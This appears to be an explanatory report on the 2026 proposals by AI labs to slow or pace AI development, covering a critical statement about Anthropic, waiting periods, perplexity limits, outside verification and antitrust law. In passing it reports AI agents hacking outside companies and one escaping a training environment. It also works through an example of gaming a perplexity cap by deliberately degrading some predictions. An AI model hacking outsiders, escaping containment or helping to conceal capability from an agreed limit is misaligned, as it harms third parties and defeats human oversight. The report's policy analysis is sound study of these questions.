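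### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, a group of public figures released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised it. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its safety brand to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that benefit it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

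The organisers gave three grounds, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as one of its main advantages.
- It dropped its promise to pause on its own when it rewrote its scaling policy in February.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Tegmark signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Frank (2026) counted about 430 signatures by the evening of November 19 in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*. The count had passed 1,000 by November 24, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

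Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said the signers "disagree on almost everything" except the danger of a company that believes its own dominance is good for the world. Such a broad group makes the statement more striking but also harder to interpret, because someone who wants AI development to stop and someone who wants it to go faster can both object to Anthropic's power while wanting the company to do opposite things. Some signers also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

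The statement's organisers say they singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. They do not claim in the statement that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than its rivals', and a reader could accept all the statement's accusations and still think Anthropic is the safest frontier lab.

Amodei had answered much of this before the statement appeared. Calvin's list in October included $500 billion in deals for computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, heavy internal spending to speed up AI research, and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for a slower pace. He conceded that Anthropic could have better handled a draft bill it had shared with Congress and a letter that blamed a misconfiguration for Claude's hacking of outsiders. He wrote that something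 would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size "didn't get harshly criticized basically every day".

Racing is ordinary business for a frontier lab, so calling the spending ordinary does not refute the charge of racing. Amodei makes a stronger argument in the essay he published twelve days after the statement, where he says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signers, does not think that being more careful than the competition is enough. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), published the day after the statement, he says he is unsure whether it can be right to build such a dangerous technology because others would do it worse. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to "change the circumstances"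 that seem to force them to race.

The statement could weaken the race to the top, which depends on Anthropic's reputation. If recruits and customers stop believing that Anthropic is careful, they have less reason to tell its rivals that they chose it for its safety practices, and the rivals have less reason to copy those practices. The statement could also strengthen the race to the top, since Amodei says public criticism is one of the pressures that push companies to behave better. It did not deter investors, and Anthropic's share sale still set a record.

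## The labs' 2026 proposals to limit the speed of development

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, their employees and the White House made six proposals for slowing AI development or watching it more closely. Altman had argued in 2023 that releasing AI early was safer, and Amodei had built a company on the idea that safety research needs frontier models. Both men kept their companies in the race, but they now said AI might advance too fast for safety work to keep up. Their main reason was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building AI.

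### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 4, gives the company's internal figures. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before February 2025, when the company launched Claude Code as a research preview, the share was in the low single digits. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

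Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Writing code is also only part of building a model. If a task that takes up a share p of a project becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast, a rule known as Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of a project's time, making it eight times as fast makes the project only about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Anthropic has run into this limit, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

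In March, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Its tests suggest that Claude has improved faster at carrying out research than at choosing what to do next:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
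|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | 3 times as fast (May 2025) | 52 times as fast (April 2026) |
| Completing the most open-ended programming tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Suggesting a better next step than the researcher took | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

On the first test, a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. The last test favors Claude because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had taken a detour. When the researcher's choice was already strong, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time.

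By September, Amodei thought the effect had grown, writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. He also wanted to slow down because OpenAI's agents had hacked outside companies in July, which made him fear that a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

He saw little point in the pause that Musk and others called for in 2023, because models were not yet capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so researchers had little of that behaviour to study. That argument is reasonable for safety research but weaker for everything else a slowdown needs. Anthropic wrote in June that the world took decades to build ways of verifying other arms agreements and that "we don't have that long" for AI. Governments and labs could have started working on verification in 2023, without any strong models to study.

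### Six proposals in six months

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Main request | Whom it binds | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 4 | *When AI builds itself* | A way to slow or pause AI together | Nobody yet; Anthropic expects to join if others do | Systems that nobody has built |
| July 28 | *Pacing the Frontier* | US support for developing tools to control the pace | Nobody | Not specified |
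| September 12 | Amodei's three steps | Outside evaluators, then limits among democracies, then talks with rivals such as China | Anthropic, for the first step | Evaluators inside each lab |
| September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Independent checks on safety | Companies that made the promise | Independent auditors or evaluators |
| November 30 | Amodei's five principles | A law on testing and pace | Companies at or near the frontier, if Congress acts | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside labs |
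| November 30 | Altman and Brockman's capability limits | Shared limits on how far AI surpasses people | Nobody yet | Not specified |

In its June proposal, Anthropic wanted the world to have the *option* of a pause, and said it expected to slow down or stop temporarily if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. An agreement would have to cover labs in several countries and settle in advance what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic acknowledged that it could pause alone immediately, but thought this would mostly change which company was in front. News reports made the proposal sound stronger than it was. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) described the company as urging an industrywide pause. Scientific American was closer to the text when it wrote that the leading companies "should be ready to slow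 down".

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down either. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. People who disagree about when to slow down could therefore sign the same letter. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers on the first day, including Amodei. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reported that there were 1,224 by the next day and that OpenAI and Anthropic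 had endorsed the letter.

In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside their labs. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The order was flexible, and Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported the plan within hours, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, and Washington then "called it a hoax".

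Despite this, the White House accord of the same month includes something like Amodei's first step, but it does not limit the speed of development. The White House also made a small start on the third step by arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

His November essay turns the plan into an outline for a law with five parts:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
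2. The government or licensed outsiders test models and can block both their release and further training.
3. Evaluators work inside the labs with access like an employee's.
4. A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
5. A company cannot train or deploy a model past certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security have improved to match.

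In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws, and that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey the new rules.

Altman and Brockman published their proposal on the same day. They want labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. They did not suggest where to set the first limit, who would enforce it or what would happen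 to a lab that broke it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also defended competition, saying it "helps prevent a concentration of power".

A limit on capability would require every lab to stop at the same level, so the leader would stop first and the others would catch up. The stop would last until someone produced adequate safeguards, which might take years. A waiting period would slow each step without ever requiring a lab to stop.

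### What a waiting period would do

Imagine that a lab needs 180 days to build its next model with help from its old one, and that its newest model would make this work s times as fast. If the lab has to wait w days before using the newest model, the next one takes

w + (180 − w)/s

days to build:

| Waiting period | New model doubles the speed of research | New model makes research ten times as fast |
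|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

When AI only doubles the speed of research, the rule has a modest effect. A 14-day wait delays the next model by a week, and a 90-day wait by six and a half weeks. The rule matters much more if AI becomes extremely good at research, because the cycle still could not be shorter than the wait. Under a 90-day rule, a lab could complete at most about four cycles a year.

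Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version for itself. During that time, it will not use a frontier-advancing model in research to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work. The law Amodei wants would impose a wait four to six times as long. Without a definition of "significantly more capable", a lab could avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into several small ones.

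### The argument over perplexity

Any limit on capability requires a way to measure capability. On November 22, eight days before Altman and Brockman's statement, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that labs should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, by giving every possible token a probability. Its log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is the average over many tokens of

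−ln(probability it gave to the token that actually came next).

A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing each time between two equally likely tokens. Lower numbers are better.

OpenAI measures this on its own internal code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, to which the last column adds a conversion based on natural logarithms:

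| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Under Pachocki's proposal, labs would promise not to cross agreed limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people could better understand and monitor AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A perplexity limit may also work better than a limit on computing power, because labs keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips. A METR employee made this point in a comment reprinted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

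Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable. Loss does not reflect what models learn later through reinforcement learning, such as how to solve science problems and write code. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, Lorica writes, but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A lab that reached the limit on loss could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. The lab could also use the time to find better ways to train.

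Labs could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and so predicts ordinary text badly wherever a Z appears. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.70, which breaks a limit of 0.75. If the lab trains it to give one token in every hundred almost no probability, so that each of those tokens scores 10, its average rises to 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.79. The model then appears to be within the limit, though it has lost almost none of its ability.

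Pachocki had acknowledged several problems himself, including the difficulty of comparing labs. One reason is that labs divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,600, the first can have a log-perplexity of 1.0 and the second 0.75. Labs can correct for this by measuring loss per character. They would also need to test on the same text, and it would have to be text that none of them had trained on.

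Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other ways of pacing AI, and could be one part of a larger system. Pachocki and Kaplan hold a similar view, since both want to use several measures. Both also have a stake in the question, because a limit on pretraining would most hurt whichever company was ahead in it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three other things to track: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. These relate more directly to the danger that worries Amodei, but they depend more on a lab's judgement about what counts as research or oversight.

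### What the labs did in the same months

The labs continued to release models throughout this period. OpenAI released Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2 by then. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it published its June essay, and was a public company by the time Amodei published his five principles. OpenAI still planned to sell shares in 2027.

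In a June thread that Willison (2026) quoted, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued that if the leading lab wants a slowdown, it should stop using its best model for frontier research and give everyone else access to it. He wrote that Anthropic was doing the opposite. Howard does not want to slow AI down himself, and his rule would not necessarily do so, because a competitor could use the leading lab's model to overtake that lab. But his criticism of Anthropic was fair, because the company was warning about AI that builds AI while using its strongest model to build AI.

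From September until late November, hosting outside evaluators was the only one of Amodei's three steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. This step slowed the company least, since evaluators can observe a lab while it works at full speed.

Anthropic gave up more with its November measures. Besides the 14-day wait and the delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, it stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, and it was moving over 100 more, including several senior leaders. Amodei calls these steps experiments, according to Parekh, so Anthropic could reverse them. A lab that holds back a release can also still use the model internally, which is where AI speeds up AI research.

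Constantin reports that OpenAI said it had slowed down too, pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" after an agent escaped a training environment. It was at least the company's second such pause in two months. These pauses were responses to accidents, whereas Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay.

### Who benefits and who decides

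David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its biggest companies, controls the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. Amodei had already written in his September essay that Anthropic supports regulation even when this gets it accused of capture.

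Parts of the plan favour Anthropic. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford constant testing and a team of resident evaluators much more easily than a newcomer approaching the frontier. Tighter limits on chip sales, which Amodei also wants, would hold back Chinese competitors.

Other parts of the plan would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. The law would not apply to small developers far from the frontier. The waiting period would hurt the leader most, because it has the best model to give up, and Amodei wants to keep both liability and the states' freedom to set stricter rules. Regulatory capture therefore explains only part of the plan. A rule that helps the company proposing it can also make AI safer, so Sacks's charge is a reason for Congress to write the details itself, not to reject every rule.

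Karpf questioned more broadly whether the head of a leading AI company should be the one to design a slowdown. Amodei agrees that society "must have a say", and under his November plan the government could block a company from training a model. So far, however, the labs have decided what to measure, which evaluators to invite and how long to wait, and the public has learned of each decision afterwards.

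Some of the labs' staff doubted that the companies meant what they said. Jacob Coxon, who thought OpenAI and Anthropic cared more about beating their rivals than about safety, resigned in September, the month Amodei first called for a slowdown. Employees can see which projects get people and computing power, so his view deserves some weight, but he left before Anthropic moved its capability leads to safety work and delayed its next model. Those decisions are the best available evidence against his view, provided the company sticks to them once a rival pulls ahead.

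### Whether outsiders could check

Anthropic explained in June why a pause would be hard to verify. A lab can hide a training run much more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and the chips have many ordinary uses. A lab that secretly carries on while others pause could also take the lead. Agreements to limit weapons can rely partly on satellites, but a data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

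Evaluators inside the labs could see the difference, and Amodei calls them "the key step for verifiability". But they can help only at companies that let them in, and a hotline with China does not give evaluators access to Chinese labs.

The first results also show how competition can limit openness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an outside study of how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Researchers at both METR and Anthropic had access to that evidence but remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret it.

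The details that would prove a lab has slowed down may also show its rivals how to speed up. Pachocki chose to publish OpenAI's perplexity figures even though they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic published its own curve 12 days later. A single number per model probably reveals much less than a description of research methods, so it is easier to share, but it is also weaker evidence that a lab has slowed down.

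### Why competition law gets in the way

Even labs that trusted each other might not be legally free to agree on a slower pace. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering the companies' reasons. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to release better models before a certain date, a court could see this as a limit on output, because customers would have to keep paying for weaker models.

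Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had banned engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. In 1969 the Justice Department sued America's largest carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. AI labs would be delaying a technology that might endanger the public rather than one that would protect it, but like the carmakers, they would be competitors agreeing to hold back their research.

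Competition law allows some kinds of cooperation. Any lab can slow down alone, so the law does not excuse a company that could afford to do so. Labs can jointly ask Congress for rules, as their employees did in July when they appealed to the government. Agreements on how to test models are easier to defend legally than agreements on when to release them. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

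Pachocki's suggestion that each lab adopt a common limit is harder to classify. Companies can legally copy one another, but if one publicly invites its rivals to hold back and they all do, a court might infer an agreement. A law like the one Amodei proposes would largely remove this risk, because Congress would set the limits and the labs would not need an agreement among themselves.
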